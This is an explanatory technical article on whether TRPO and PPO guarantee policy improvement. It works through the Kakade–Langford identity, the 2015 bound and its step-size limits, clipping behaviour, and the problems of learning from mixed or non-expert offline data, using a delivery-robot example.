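# Are TRPO and PPO safe ways to improve a policy? The improvement guarantee and its limits with mixed or non-expert data

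## What does it mean to improve a policy safely?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards how to act. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and training repeatedly replaces the policy with a somewhat better one. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) are two widely used algorithms for doing this. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) introduced TRPO in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* and proved that an idealised version of it never makes a policy worse. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, and designed it to be as reliable as TRPO and much simpler to program.

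TRPO and PPO have a reputation for steady improvement. How far they deserve it depends on where the data come from and which of two meanings of "safe" we use.

### States, actions and the value of a choice

The usual model of the agent's task is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a next state, whose probability depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The discounted return is the sum of the rewards, with a reward t steps from now weighted by γ^t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. J(π) is the expected discounted return when the agent follows π from the start.

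Suppose a delivery robot is at a junction. If it takes the road, it earns a reward of 6 and the trip ends. If it takes the shortcut, it earns nothing and arrives at a gate. There it can wait, which earns 10, or turn back, which earns 0, and either way the trip ends. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The robot's old policy takes the road with probability 0.9 and the shortcut with probability 0.1. At the gate, it waits with probability 0.8.

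Three functions describe how good this policy is.

- The state value V(s) is the expected discounted return from state s when the agent follows the policy. At the gate it is 0.8 × 10 = 8.
- The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. At the junction, Q is 6 for the road and 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 for the shortcut, so V(junction) is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 7.2 = 6.12.
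- The advantage A(s, a) is Q(s, a) − V(s). It is −0.12 for the road and +1.08 for the shortcut.

An action's advantage depends on the policy. If the robot waited at the gate only half the time, the shortcut would be worth 4.5 and its advantage would be negative.

Suppose a new policy chooses road and shortcut with probability 0.5 each and leaves the gate alone. Its expected return is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 7.2 = 6.60, a gain of 0.48. The old policy's advantages, weighted by the new policy's probabilities, give the same number: 0.5 × (−0.12) + 0.5 × 1.08 = 0.48. An identity from Kakade and Langford (2002) extends this to longer tasks, where the gain is the sum of these weighted advantages over all the states the new policy visits, discounted for time.

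Nobody knows which states the new policy will visit until it is run, so TRPO and PPO maximise a surrogate objective, an estimate of the gain that counts each state as often as the old policy visits it. This estimate can be misleading. Suppose the update also makes the robot wait at the gate only half the time. The advantages at the gate are +2 for waiting and −8 for turning back, which average to −3 under the new probabilities. The old policy reaches the gate on one trip in ten, so after discounting, the change at the gate lowers the surrogate by only 0.09 × 3 = 0.27, leaving an estimated gain of 0.21. But the new policy reaches the gate on half of its trips, so the actual reduction is 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, and the expected return falls by 0.87.

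A trust region is the remedy: a set of new policies close enough to the old one for the surrogate to deserve belief.

### How far apart are two policies?

Researchers use several measures of "close enough." The table gives each one for the robot's change at the junction. The last column shows a second change of the same size that starts from a rarer shortcut.

| Measure | Formula | Shortcut 0.10 → 0.50 | Shortcut 0.01 → 0.41 |
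|---|---|---|---|
| Probability ratio, road | new / old | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Probability ratio, shortcut | new / old | 5 | 41 |
| Total variation | ½ Σ \|new − old\| | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| D_KL(old‖new) | Σ old × ln(old / new) | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| D_KL(new‖old) | Σ new × ln(new / old) | 0.51 | 1.22 |
| Chi-squared divergence | Σ (new − old)² / old | 1.78 | 16.16 |

The sums are over the actions in one state. Total variation is the easiest to interpret. It is the amount of probability that moved from the road to the shortcut, which is 40 percentage points in both columns because it doesn't depend on how rare the shortcut was before. The chi-squared divergence divides by the old probability, so it is nine times larger in the second column.

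The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is an average of the logarithm of a probability ratio, and its value depends on which policy's probabilities weight the average. TRPO limits D_KL(old‖new), which is weighted by the old policy's probabilities, so an action that the old policy hardly ever took contributes little. D_KL(new‖old) is weighted by the new policy's probabilities. Papers use the names "forward" and "backward" inconsistently, so it is safer to write the order out. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) uses "forward" for D_KL(old‖new), while other papers use it for the opposite direction.

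Pinsker's inequality, in the form that *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) uses, limits total variation to at most the square root of half the KL divergence. For the robot's first change, that limit is 0.43 in the old-to-new direction and 0.51 in the other, and the true value of 0.40 is below both. A small KL divergence in either direction therefore guarantees a small total variation, but it guarantees much less about the ratio for any single action.

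PPO works directly with the probability ratio. Its objective removes the incentive to move the ratio outside a range around 1, such as 0.8 to 1.2.

### Fresh data and fixed data

The advantages so far have been exact because the example specified every probability and reward. A real agent has to estimate advantages from experience, and those estimates depend heavily on which policy produced the experience.

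In their standard form, TRPO and PPO learn from fresh data. The agent collects a batch of trajectories (sequences of states, actions and rewards) with its current policy, updates the policy on that batch, and collects the next batch with the updated policy. The behaviour policy β, which produced the data, is therefore the same policy the algorithm is about to improve, and its action probabilities are recorded. If an update makes the policy worse, the drop in rewards will be visible in the next batch.

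In offline reinforcement learning, also known as batch reinforcement learning, the learner must produce a policy from a fixed dataset without interacting with the environment. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual reasons for this restriction, which are that interaction may be too expensive or dangerous. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, add that when many devices or laboratories gather data in parallel, bandwidth and privacy limits make it easier to collect one large dataset and train on it afterwards. They also point out that people supervise data collection in dialogue systems, drug tests, crop management and medicine. The dataset then records what the person saw and did, but not their policy, which is how likely they were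 to choose each possible action.

A fixed dataset is mixed if several policies contributed to it. It is non-expert if some or all of those policies performed the task poorly, and of unknown origin if nobody recorded which policy took each action and with what probability. A dataset can have one of these properties without the others. For example, *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) allows data from many policies but requires every trajectory to be labeled with the policy that produced it, so the data may be mixed but are never of unknown origin.

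The Atari Grand Challenge dataset has all three properties. In *The Atari Grand Challenge Dataset*, Kurin, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) put five Atari games on a website, let anyone play, and stored the players' inputs. They kept every game with a score above zero, including games that players abandoned by closing the browser tab. The dataset contains 2,367 games, about 45 hours of play. Scores range from 25 to 41,425 at Q\*bert and from 10 to 29,311 at Ms. Pacman. An earlier set of demonstrations, which Kurin and colleagues use for comparison, has no Q\*bert score below 80,700. The dataset includes the inputs and scores for every game, but it cannot include the probabilities with which players chose their actions.

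The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale when logs come from several operators of one machine. Suppose ten people each steer the delivery robot by hand for the same number of trips. Nine always take the road and the tenth always takes the shortcut, so the robot takes the road on 90% of trips in the pooled log. The average behaviour is the single policy that takes each action in a state as often as it was taken there in the pooled data. At the junction, this policy is exactly the robot's old policy, even though none of the ten operators behaved that way.

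### Two promises that share a word

Monotonic improvement means that no update lowers the policy's true expected return J, so J(π₀) ≤ J(π₁) ≤ J(π₂) and so on. Schulman and colleagues proved in 2015 that a procedure has this property if it maximises the surrogate minus a penalty on the KL divergence. The proof needs no confidence level or sample size because it assumes "exact evaluation of the advantage values". For TRPO as people actually run it, the same paper says only that it "tends to give monotonic improvement". *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (October 2026), on the training of language models, still used the stronger wording, presenting the underlying bound as a "formal monotonic improvement guarantee".

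Safe policy improvement is a promise about finite data. It starts from a baseline, the policy that the new one must not fall below, and requires that

Pr( J(new) ≥ J(baseline) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here ζ is the margin by which the new policy may fall short, and δ is the accepted probability, over the random draw of the dataset, that it falls short by more. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017), the baseline is the policy that collected the data. Thomas and colleagues instead let the user set any minimum level of performance, and their algorithm may report that it found no solution. They add that calling a policy safe in this sense describes what the data justify believing about it, not a property of the policy itself. The condition also does not require any improvement. As Galesloot and colleagues note, ζ is slack, so a policy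 slightly worse than the baseline can satisfy the condition.

The two promises differ greatly in the robot example. Suppose the log contains fifty trips under the old policy, five of them by the shortcut. A learner averages the discounted returns for each action and switches entirely to whichever action looks better, leaving the gate as it was. With exact values, it would choose the shortcut and raise the expected return from 6.12 to 7.2. But a shortcut trip returns 9 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so the average of five such trips beats the road's 6 only if at least four succeed, which has a probability of about 74%. In the other 26% of cases, the learner abandons the shortcut and the expected return drops to 6.

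That loss of 0.12 is a small example of an improvement penalty, the possible loss in true return from acting on wrong value estimates. The learner's rule improves the policy every time when the advantages are exact, but it does not meet the requirement for safe policy improvement with ζ = 0 and δ = 0.05.

Thomas and colleagues had already made this distinction in 2015 about conservative policy iteration, the 2002 method whose bound TRPO generalises. They wrote that its analysis does show monotone improvement, but was meant to explain how the method scales to larger problems and offers no practical assurance. When they tried to use it for that assurance on a small grid world, the method needed more trajectories than their plots covered before it would change the policy at all, which shows that a guarantee can hold and still be useless with the amount of data people have.

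Monotone improvement also compares each policy with the one just before it, whereas safe policy improvement compares the final policy with a baseline that someone has to choose. That choice is easy when one known policy collected the data. When the data came from many unknown policies, it is not obvious whether the baseline should be their average behaviour, the best of them, or something else.

A third question is whether a policy obeys a safety constraint, such as a speed limit. A robot can earn a higher return than its baseline policy and still break the limit on every trip.

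### The dispute

Sarafian, Tamar and Kraus (2018), in *Constrained Policy Improvement for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, call TRPO and PPO "well-known monotonic improvement methods" but argue that both can be unsafe when the learner works from observations of unknown policies. This is because value estimates are least reliable for the actions that appear least often in the data, and neither algorithm's limit on policy change reliably stops the new policy from choosing such actions often. Their main test used four games from the Atari Grand Challenge dataset. They pooled all the players and treated the average behaviour as the policy to improve.

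None of this contradicts the 2015 theorem, which assumes exact advantages. Sarafian and colleagues study what happens without them. The TRPO and PPO papers also don't present their algorithms as ways to learn from a log of someone else's behavior, and the method in the PPO paper keeps sampling from its own current policy. Sarafian and colleagues dispute the inference that a method is safe to apply to whatever data we have because it never makes the policy worse when the values are exact.

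How much this criticism matters is partly an empirical question. In large datasets, errors in the estimates might be too small to matter, or a tight trust region might prevent most of the damage even though nobody designed it for that purpose. The criticism may also apply beyond crowdsourced play, because Sarafian and colleagues write that TRPO and PPO do not guarantee improvement "when learning from a finite experience", and a fresh batch from the agent's own current policy is also finite.

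## Where does TRPO's guarantee of steady improvement come from?

The 2015 theorem starts from an exact formula for the difference between two policies' returns, then bounds the surrogate objective's error in estimating that difference.

### An exact formula for the gain

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved what is now called the performance difference identity. For any two policies,

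J(new) − J(old) = Σ_t γ^t E_new[ A_old(s_t, a_t) ].

E_new is the average over trajectories that the new policy generates, and A_old is the old policy's advantage. An action's advantage is the expected value of r + γV_old(s′) − V_old(s), which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. The proof adds these terms along a trajectory, discounting each for time. The value of every state after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. This leaves the discounted sum of rewards minus V_old of the starting state, and the average of that difference over the new policy's trajectories is J(new) − J(old).

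Grouping the terms by state gives the form that TRPO uses:

J(new) − J(old) = Σ_s ρ_new(s) Σ_a new(a|s) A_old(s, a).

Here ρ_new(s) is the expected number of visits to state s under the new policy, with later visits discounted. For the robot that changes its behaviour at both the junction and the gate, the formula gives 1 × 0.48 + 0.45 × (−3) = −0.87, as before.

The identity holds however different the two policies are. If the inner sum, the new policy's expected advantage, is at least zero in every state, the return cannot fall, because visit frequencies are never negative. Classical policy iteration relies on this when it computes exact advantages and switches to the best action in every state. But with approximate values, Schulman and colleagues expect some states to have a negative sum. Kakade and Langford cite a standard result that switching fully to the apparently best actions can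 lower the return by up to 2γe/(1−γ) when the value estimates are wrong by at most e. At γ = 0.99, that is 198 times e. Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safe Policy Iteration* that a sequence of such updates may oscillate instead of improving.

If an update improves the choice of action in some states and worsens it in others, its overall effect depends on how often the new policy visits each state. The learner's existing data don't show those frequencies, because they depend on the new policy's earlier choices and on how the environment responds to them.

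### Replacing the new policy's visits with the old one's

The surrogate objective uses the visits that the learner has already observed:

L(new) = J(old) + Σ_s ρ_old(s) Σ_a new(a|s) A_old(s, a).

L and J have the same value and slope when the new policy equals the old one. A small enough step that raises L therefore also raises J, but the slope alone doesn't determine how small the step has to be.

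Suppose the robot follows the proposed new policy with probability α at each decision and the old policy otherwise, so a larger α means a larger step. The surrogate gain is 0.21α, but the true gain is 0.21α − 1.08α². The second term appears because the robot both reaches the gate more often and behaves worse there, and these two changes compound. The true return is higher than the old policy's for any positive α below about 0.19, with a best gain of about 0.01 near α = 0.10, but the surrogate keeps rising until α = 1.

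### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford built an algorithm, conservative policy iteration, on this kind of blending. It finds a policy π′ that mostly picks actions with high advantages, then moves only part of the way towards it:

new = (1 − α) × old + α × π′.

They proved a lower bound on the resulting return. In the slightly weaker and simpler form that Schulman and colleagues give, it is

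J(new) ≥ L(new) − 2εγα² / (1−γ)²,

where ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the expected advantage of π′.

The bound contains α² because an error requires two departures from the old policy, one to reach an unexpected state and another to act differently there. The blended policy is equivalent to flipping a biased coin at each step that selects π′ with probability α and the old policy otherwise. The old policy's expected advantage is zero in every state, so the blend's expected advantage is α times that of π′. Until the coin first selects π′, the agent has behaved exactly as the old policy would, and the surrogate's state frequencies are correct. The probability that the coin has selected π′ at least once before step t is 1 − (1−α)^t. Only in those cases can the surrogate's state frequencies be wrong, and the error at that step is then at most 2αε. Adding up the steps gives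 a total proportional to α² when α is small.

The bound also gives a safe step size. Let 𝔸 be the average advantage of π′ over the states that the old policy visits, and let R be the largest possible reward. Kakade and Langford multiply all values by 1−γ so that they lie between 0 and R. On that scale, a step size of α = (1−γ)𝔸/(4R) guarantees a gain of at least 𝔸²/(8R). If γ is 0.99 and 𝔸 is a tenth of R, then α is 0.00025, so the new policy follows π′ on an average of one decision in 4,000, and the guaranteed gain is 0.125% of R.

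The bound is more conservative than the robot's task requires. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 3, the simplified penalty is 540α², which is 500 times the true loss of 1.08α². The bound therefore guarantees an improvement only for α below about 0.0004, although any α up to 0.19 would improve the policy. The penalty is this large because the bound has to cover every task with the same γ and ε, including tasks that never end, while the robot's trip ends after two decisions. Kakade and Langford write that their original bound is exact for every α in a two-state example, but they do not print the example. A better proof therefore could not make the bound less conservative without using more information about the task.

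Their analysis does cover sampling error. The algorithm estimates 𝔸 from enough trajectories to be confident about its sign, and stops when the estimate becomes too small. With probability at least 1 − δ, every update it makes is an improvement. But this version needs to restart the agent in states drawn from a chosen distribution, which is impossible with a fixed log. The guarantee also applies only to the return from those restart states. Kakade and Langford acknowledge that an algorithm generally can't also improve the return from the task's real starting states at every update.

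### TRPO's bound for any two policies

Schulman and colleagues call mixture policies "unwieldy and restrictive in practice". A neural network is normally updated by changing its weights, and the result is not a mixture of the old network and another one. Their main theoretical step was to extend the bound to any pair of policies by giving α a new meaning: the largest total variation between the two policies in any state. They proved that

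J(new) ≥ L(new) − 4εγα² / (1−γ)²,

where ε is now the largest absolute advantage of any single action in any state.

The proof replaces the coin with a technique called coupling, which runs both policies on the same random numbers. At the junction, both policies use the same random number between 0 and 1. The old policy takes the shortcut if the number is below 0.1, and the new policy takes it if the number is below 0.5. Each policy still takes the shortcut with its original probability, and they disagree only when the number falls between 0.1 and 0.5. This happens 40% of the time, which is exactly their total variation. Any two policies can be coupled this way, so if their total variation is at most α in every state, they agree with probability at least 1 − α at each step.

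The earlier argument then applies. The two trajectories are identical until the first disagreement, and the probability of a disagreement before step t is at most 1 − (1−α)^t. The constant is 4 instead of 2 because the new policy's expected advantage in a state can now be as large as 2αε. The policies disagree with probability at most α, and when they do, the advantages of their actions can differ by up to 2ε.

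The last step converts total variation to KL divergence. Schulman and colleagues use the fact that the square of the total variation is no larger than the KL divergence, which gives

J(new) ≥ L(new) − C × max_s D_KL(old‖new), with C = 4εγ / (1−γ)².

Pinsker's inequality is sharper and would halve C. Total variation is the same in both directions, so a bound with D_KL(new‖old) is equally valid, and *PPO in the Fisher-Rao geometry* (2025) uses that form. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give the constant in the total variation form as 2, though the 2015 proof gives 4. They also note that the bound is undefined at γ = 1, so they derive a separate one for text generation.

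For the robot's full update, α is 0.4 and the largest absolute advantage is 8, for turning back at the gate. The penalty is about 461, so the theorem guarantees only that the return will not fall below −454. This guarantee is useless because the robot's return can never be negative. The bound becomes informative only for much smaller updates.

### Why repeating the update cannot lower the return

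Write M(π) for the right-hand side of the bound, the surrogate minus the penalty. Two facts are enough to establish monotonic improvement:

- For every policy π, J(π) ≥ M(π).
- At the old policy the penalty is zero and the surrogate equals the true return, so M(old) = J(old).

Now choose the new policy to maximise M. The old policy was one of the candidates, so M(new) is at least M(old). Putting these together,

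J(new) ≥ M(new) ≥ M(old) = J(old).

The learner then collects data with the new policy, builds a new M around it and repeats the step. This is called a minorisation–maximisation algorithm because each round maximises a function that lies below the true objective and touches it at the current point. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the same argument for the total variation form of the bound.

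The guarantee holds for any new policy with M(new) ≥ M(old), so the learner doesn't have to find the exact maximum. The search can be restricted to policies that a particular neural network can represent, provided the old policy is among them, because the learner can then keep the old policy if it finds nothing better.

In principle, the procedure also does not stop too early. For a small step, the surrogate gain is proportional to the step size, while the KL divergence is proportional to its square, as long as the old policy gives every action some probability. So if any state the old policy visits has an action with a positive advantage, and the learner can freely change the action probabilities in each state, a small enough step is guaranteed to improve the policy.

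### How small is a certified step?

If γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, then C = 4 × 0.99 / 0.01² = 39,600, and the guarantee covers an update only if its surrogate gain is more than 39,600 times the maximum KL divergence.

The surrogate gain has a ceiling of its own. In any state, the new policy's expected advantage is at most 2ε times the total variation. Discounted visits add up to 1/(1−γ) = 100 over all states, so the total gain is at most 200 times the largest total variation. By Pinsker's inequality, this is at most 141 × √KL, where KL is the maximum over states. For a certified improvement we therefore need

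141 × √KL > 39,600 × KL,

which requires KL to be below about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. Above that level, the bound cannot certify any update as an improvement, however good its surrogate looks. In general the limit is (1−γ)²/(8γ²). The size of the advantages drops out because it scales the possible gain and the penalty equally.

| γ | C when ε = 1 | Upper limit on certifiable KL | Most probability that can move in one state |
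|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 360 | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 2.8 percentage points |
| 0.99 | 39,600 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.25 percentage points |
| 0.999 | 3,996,000 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.025 percentage points |

At γ = 0.99, a policy that chooses between two actions with equal probability could shift to at most about 50.25% and 49.75% in one update. The guaranteed gain from that update is at most ε/(8γ), or about 0.13ε. Using the sharper constant from Pinsker's inequality would raise the KL limit only fourfold, to about 5 × 10⁻⁵.

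These calculations also assume that ε is known. *Align and Filter* (2026) points out that the corresponding term in a closely related bound is hard to evaluate because it is a maximum over all states. The version in *PPO in the Fisher-Rao geometry* uses the largest absolute reward instead of ε. Its multiplier is 4γ/(1−γ)³ times that reward, or 3.96 million when the largest absolute reward is 1 and γ = 0.99.

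Schulman and colleagues wrote that the theoretical coefficient "leads to prohibitively small steps". In their experiments, they instead allowed an average KL divergence of 0.01 per update, nearly 800 times the largest maximum KL divergence at which the bound could guarantee improvement with the same discount factor.

### What the proof requires

The first condition is that the advantages are exact and are those of the policy that produced the data. The surrogate combines ρ_old with A_old, and the proof requires both to come from the same policy. Schulman and colleagues write that Kakade and Langford's treatment of estimation error would also apply here, but they omit it for simplicity.

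*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* extends the bound to the case where estimates replace the exact values. This adds a second penalty, which in each state is twice the largest error in any action's advantage, multiplied by the total variation. The original penalty shrinks with the square of the step, so a small enough step makes it negligible. The new penalty shrinks only in proportion to the step, as the expected gain does, so smaller steps don't make it negligible relative to the gain.

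Suppose three of the five shortcut trips in the robot's log succeeded. The shortcut's estimated value is then 5.4, below the road's 6, although its true value is 7.2. If the robot moves probability p from the shortcut to the road, the estimated gain is 0.6p, but the actual result is a loss of 1.2p. A smaller p makes the loss smaller, but any positive p still causes a loss.

Monotonic improvement can be proved even with sampling error included, but it takes a lot of data. Papini (2020), in *Safe Policy Optimization*, uses a different bound to derive an algorithm that improves the policy at each update with a chosen probability. The algorithm collects more trajectories whenever the estimated direction of improvement is too uncertain. In a simple control problem with one state variable and one policy parameter, it needed on the order of 10,000 trajectories per update and still converged very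 slowly. More data alone will not remove errors that come from a value function that cannot fit the true values. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* accounts for these approximation errors by including them in the lower bound that its algorithm maximises.

The proof also assumes that the old policy's action probabilities are known. The learner needs them to calculate the KL penalty and the probability ratios that weight sampled actions when it estimates the surrogate. The argument for monotonic improvement also depends on them, because the learner must be able to keep the old policy when it finds nothing better. A learner with only an approximate copy of the old policy can keep the copy, but the copy's return may already be lower than the old policy's.

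Finally, the limit on policy change has to hold in every state, including states that the old policy rarely visits. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, partly relax this condition. Their bound replaces the maximum total variation with an average over the states the old policy visits:

J(new) − J(old) ≥ 1/(1−γ) × E_old[ Ā(s) − 2γε′/(1−γ) × TV(s) ].

E_old is the average over the old policy's discounted visits, Ā(s) is the new policy's expected advantage in state s, and TV(s) is the total variation in that state. But ε′ is the largest absolute value of Ā(s) in any state, so a drastic change in one rarely visited state can still make the penalty large. For the robot's full update, ε′ is 3 because of the gate, which the old policy reaches on one trip in ten.

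A large task has too many states to check them all, so *Fibration Policy Optimization* replaces the true maximum divergence with the largest divergence among the sampled states. If the robot had never taken the shortcut, its data would contain no visits to the gate, and the sampled maximum would not reflect a change in the robot's behaviour there.

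## Do TRPO and PPO, as they are run, keep the guarantee?

The procedure in the theorem takes steps too small to be useful. TRPO approximates that procedure, and PPO replaces its penalty with a different mechanism. The proof doesn't apply to either algorithm, even when the agent learns from fresh data collected with its current policy.

### From the theorem to a working algorithm

In 2015, Schulman and colleagues made four changes to get from the theorem to TRPO.

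| In the theorem | In TRPO as run | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of C times the KL divergence | Fixed limit δ on the KL divergence, 0.01 in all their experiments | C makes the steps tiny, and a smaller coefficient is hard to choose reliably |
| Largest D_KL(old‖new) in any state | Average D_KL(old‖new) over sampled states | A separate limit for every state is impractical |
| Maximum of the surrogate minus the penalty | Approximate maximum of the surrogate within the limit | Exact optimisation of a neural network is too expensive |
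| Exact advantages | Estimates from sampled returns | Nobody knows the exact values |

TRPO starts each update by collecting a batch of trajectories from the current policy. It approximates the surrogate as a linear function of the network's weights and the KL divergence as a quadratic one, which gives a direction and a maximum step length. A line search then uses the batch to estimate the surrogate and the average KL after that step, and shortens the step until the surrogate has improved and the KL is within δ. Schulman and colleagues report that without the line search, the algorithm occasionally took large steps that ruined performance. But the line search never runs the new policy, so it can't detect an update that raises the surrogate but lowers the return.

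TRPO's limit of 0.01 on the average KL divergence is nearly 800 times the largest maximum KL divergence at which the bound can guarantee improvement, given the discount factor of 0.99 used in its experiments. The maximum is at least as large as the average, so the bound can't guarantee improvement for any update that uses the full 0.01. If the KL divergence is 0.01 in every state, the penalty is 396 times the largest advantage, while the surrogate gain is at most 14 times the largest advantage. The performance difference identity alone limits any loss to 14 times the largest advantage, so the theorem gives no further information about the worst case at this step size.

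Later users have allowed even larger steps. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) tuned TRPO on three simulated robots and chose limits of 0.04, 0.07 and 0.13, about 3,000 to 10,000 times the certifiable maximum.

Averaging over states loosens the limit further. In ten trips under the old policy, the delivery robot visits the junction ten times and the gate once. If an update changes the policy only at the gate, an average limit of 0.01 allows the probability of waiting there to fall from 80% to about 58%. A limit of 0.01 in every state would allow it to fall only to about 74%. If the old policy reached the gate on only one trip in a thousand, an update could reduce the probability of waiting there almost to zero and still satisfy the average limit.

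Schulman and colleagues tested a limit on the maximum KL only on cart-pole, a small balancing task, because it was intractable on anything larger. The policy learned somewhat more slowly than with a limit on the average KL and otherwise behaved similarly. This result is weak evidence about large tasks, where rarely visited states are much more common.

A fixed limit does support a different guarantee, which caps how much a single trust region update can lower the return. Achiam and colleagues derived it from their average-based bound, and *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* contains a similar result. With exact advantages, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, Achiam and colleagues' bound allows a loss of up to 1,400 times ε′, the new policy's largest expected advantage in any state. This is also uninformative, because the performance difference identity already limits the loss to 100 times ε′.

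### What clipping does

PPO drops the KL limit and makes several passes of ordinary gradient ascent over each batch. For each sampled action, the term it maximises is

min( r × Â, clip(r, 1 − c, 1 + c) × Â ).

Here r is the probability ratio, Â is the estimated advantage, and c sets the width of the clip range (ε in the PPO paper, with a suggested value of 0.2). The clip function leaves r unchanged inside the range and otherwise replaces it with the nearer end of the range. The term is r × Â inside the range, as in the surrogate. There are four cases outside it.

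| Estimated advantage | Ratio | Value of the term | What its gradient does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above 1 + c | (1 + c) × Â, a constant | Nothing |
| Positive | Below 1 − c | r × Â | Raises the action's probability |
| Negative | Below 1 − c | (1 − c) × Â, a constant | Nothing |
| Negative | Above 1 + c | r × Â | Lowers the action's probability |

When a ratio leaves the range in the direction the advantage favours, the term becomes flat and stops pushing the ratio further. The gradient still pushes the ratio back if it leaves in the wrong direction. But the flat term doesn't prevent the ratio from moving further out, because it adds no penalty for doing so. For example, the shortcut at the robot's junction has an advantage of 1.08, so its term is 1.30 at a ratio of 1.2 and still 1.30 at a ratio of 5.

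Changes in the probabilities of other actions can also push an action's ratio out of the range. The shortcut's term becomes flat when its probability reaches 0.12. The road has a negative advantage, so its term keeps rising as its probability falls from 0.90 to 0.72. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so the shortcut's probability is then 0.28, a ratio of 2.8. Estimation error does not cause this, because the advantages in this example are exact. Beyond 0.28 both terms are flat, so if PPO kept optimising on the same batch, the objective would not push the policy back.

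Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, proved a general version of this. A small gradient step moves an out-of-range ratio further out whenever the gradient of the whole objective points in the direction the action's own term would have favoured without clipping. They checked a million samples from benchmark tasks and found that this condition held in 25% to 45% of them, depending on the task. On almost all the tasks, some ratios exceeded 4, although the upper limit of the range was 1.2.

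Clipping also has no effect on the first gradient step because every ratio starts at 1, as *Are Deep Policy Gradient Algorithms Truly Policy Gradient Algorithms?* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) points out. The length of that step depends on the learning rate and the steepness of the objective.

Even if PPO kept every ratio r between 0.8 and 1.2, that limit would be too loose for the theorem to guarantee improvement. The total variation in a state is half the average of |r − 1| over the old policy's actions, so an update could still move up to 10 percentage points of probability in any state. At γ = 0.99, the theorem can guarantee improvement only for shifts of at most 0.25 percentage points.

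### What the two papers claimed

Neither paper promised that its algorithm would keep the guarantee. Schulman and colleagues themselves list TRPO's main departures from the theorem.

The PPO paper contains no improvement theorem. In 2017, Schulman and colleagues wrote that they wanted an algorithm that "emulates the monotonic improvement of TRPO", and that clipping "removes the incentive" to move the probability ratio outside the clipping range. They call the clipped objective a lower bound, but it only bounds the surrogate, which can be higher than the true gain.

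"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compares versions of the objective experimentally, training each one three times on each of seven simulated robot tasks. Scores were scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with c = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Versions with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.62 to 0.74. The version with neither averaged −0.39 because on one task it ended up much worse than the random policy it started from. Limiting the update therefore made a large difference to final performance, but final scores can't show whether every update improved the policy.

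### How accurate are the estimates on fresh data?

Ilyas and colleagues examined the updates themselves, using robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Standard implementations estimate each gradient from about 2,000 state-action pairs. They computed ten of these estimates from the same policy and compared them with a reference gradient computed from ten million pairs. On the humanoid, the hardest of their tasks, the estimates were often almost uncorrelated with the reference, even while the agent's reward was rising. The estimates agreed less with the reference as training went on.

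The value estimates were also poor. Both algorithms estimate advantages with a value network, which they train to predict the return from each state. On a walking robot, this network's predictions were off by about 50%. It fitted its training targets well, but its own earlier predictions made up part of those targets.

Ilyas and colleagues then moved along individual updates on the humanoid task and measured the true return along the way, using a million state–action pairs at each point. Early in training, the surrogate and the return rose together. Later, steps that raised the surrogate often lowered the return. When they computed the updates from far more data, TRPO's surrogate matched the return much more closely, but following PPO's updates still lowered the return. Sampling error therefore seems to explain much of TRPO's problem on this task, but not all of PPO's.

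They also found that the maximum KL over sampled states was several orders of magnitude larger than the average that TRPO limits. In 2018 they reported that PPO in its most basic form failed to keep even the average KL small, but this finding did not hold in the 2020 paper. With tuned settings, basic PPO, standard PPO and TRPO all kept the average KL under control on the humanoid, though none kept the ratios within the clip range. They thank a colleague in the 2020 paper for finding a bug in the initial implementation but do not say which results it affected.

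### How much of PPO's success comes from clipping?

Standard PPO code includes features that the PPO paper barely mentions or leaves out. Engstrom and colleagues list nine, including scaling the rewards, normalising the observations and lowering the learning rate during training. They compared TRPO and PPO with and without such features, and trained at least 80 agents for each average reward below.

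| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with extra features | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with extra features | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO with extra features, no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Standard PPO beat plain TRPO by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. Without the extra features that its code adds around the objective, PPO was 56 points behind TRPO on Walker2d, 99 ahead on Hopper and 88 ahead on Humanoid. Most of PPO's lead on these tasks therefore came from those features.

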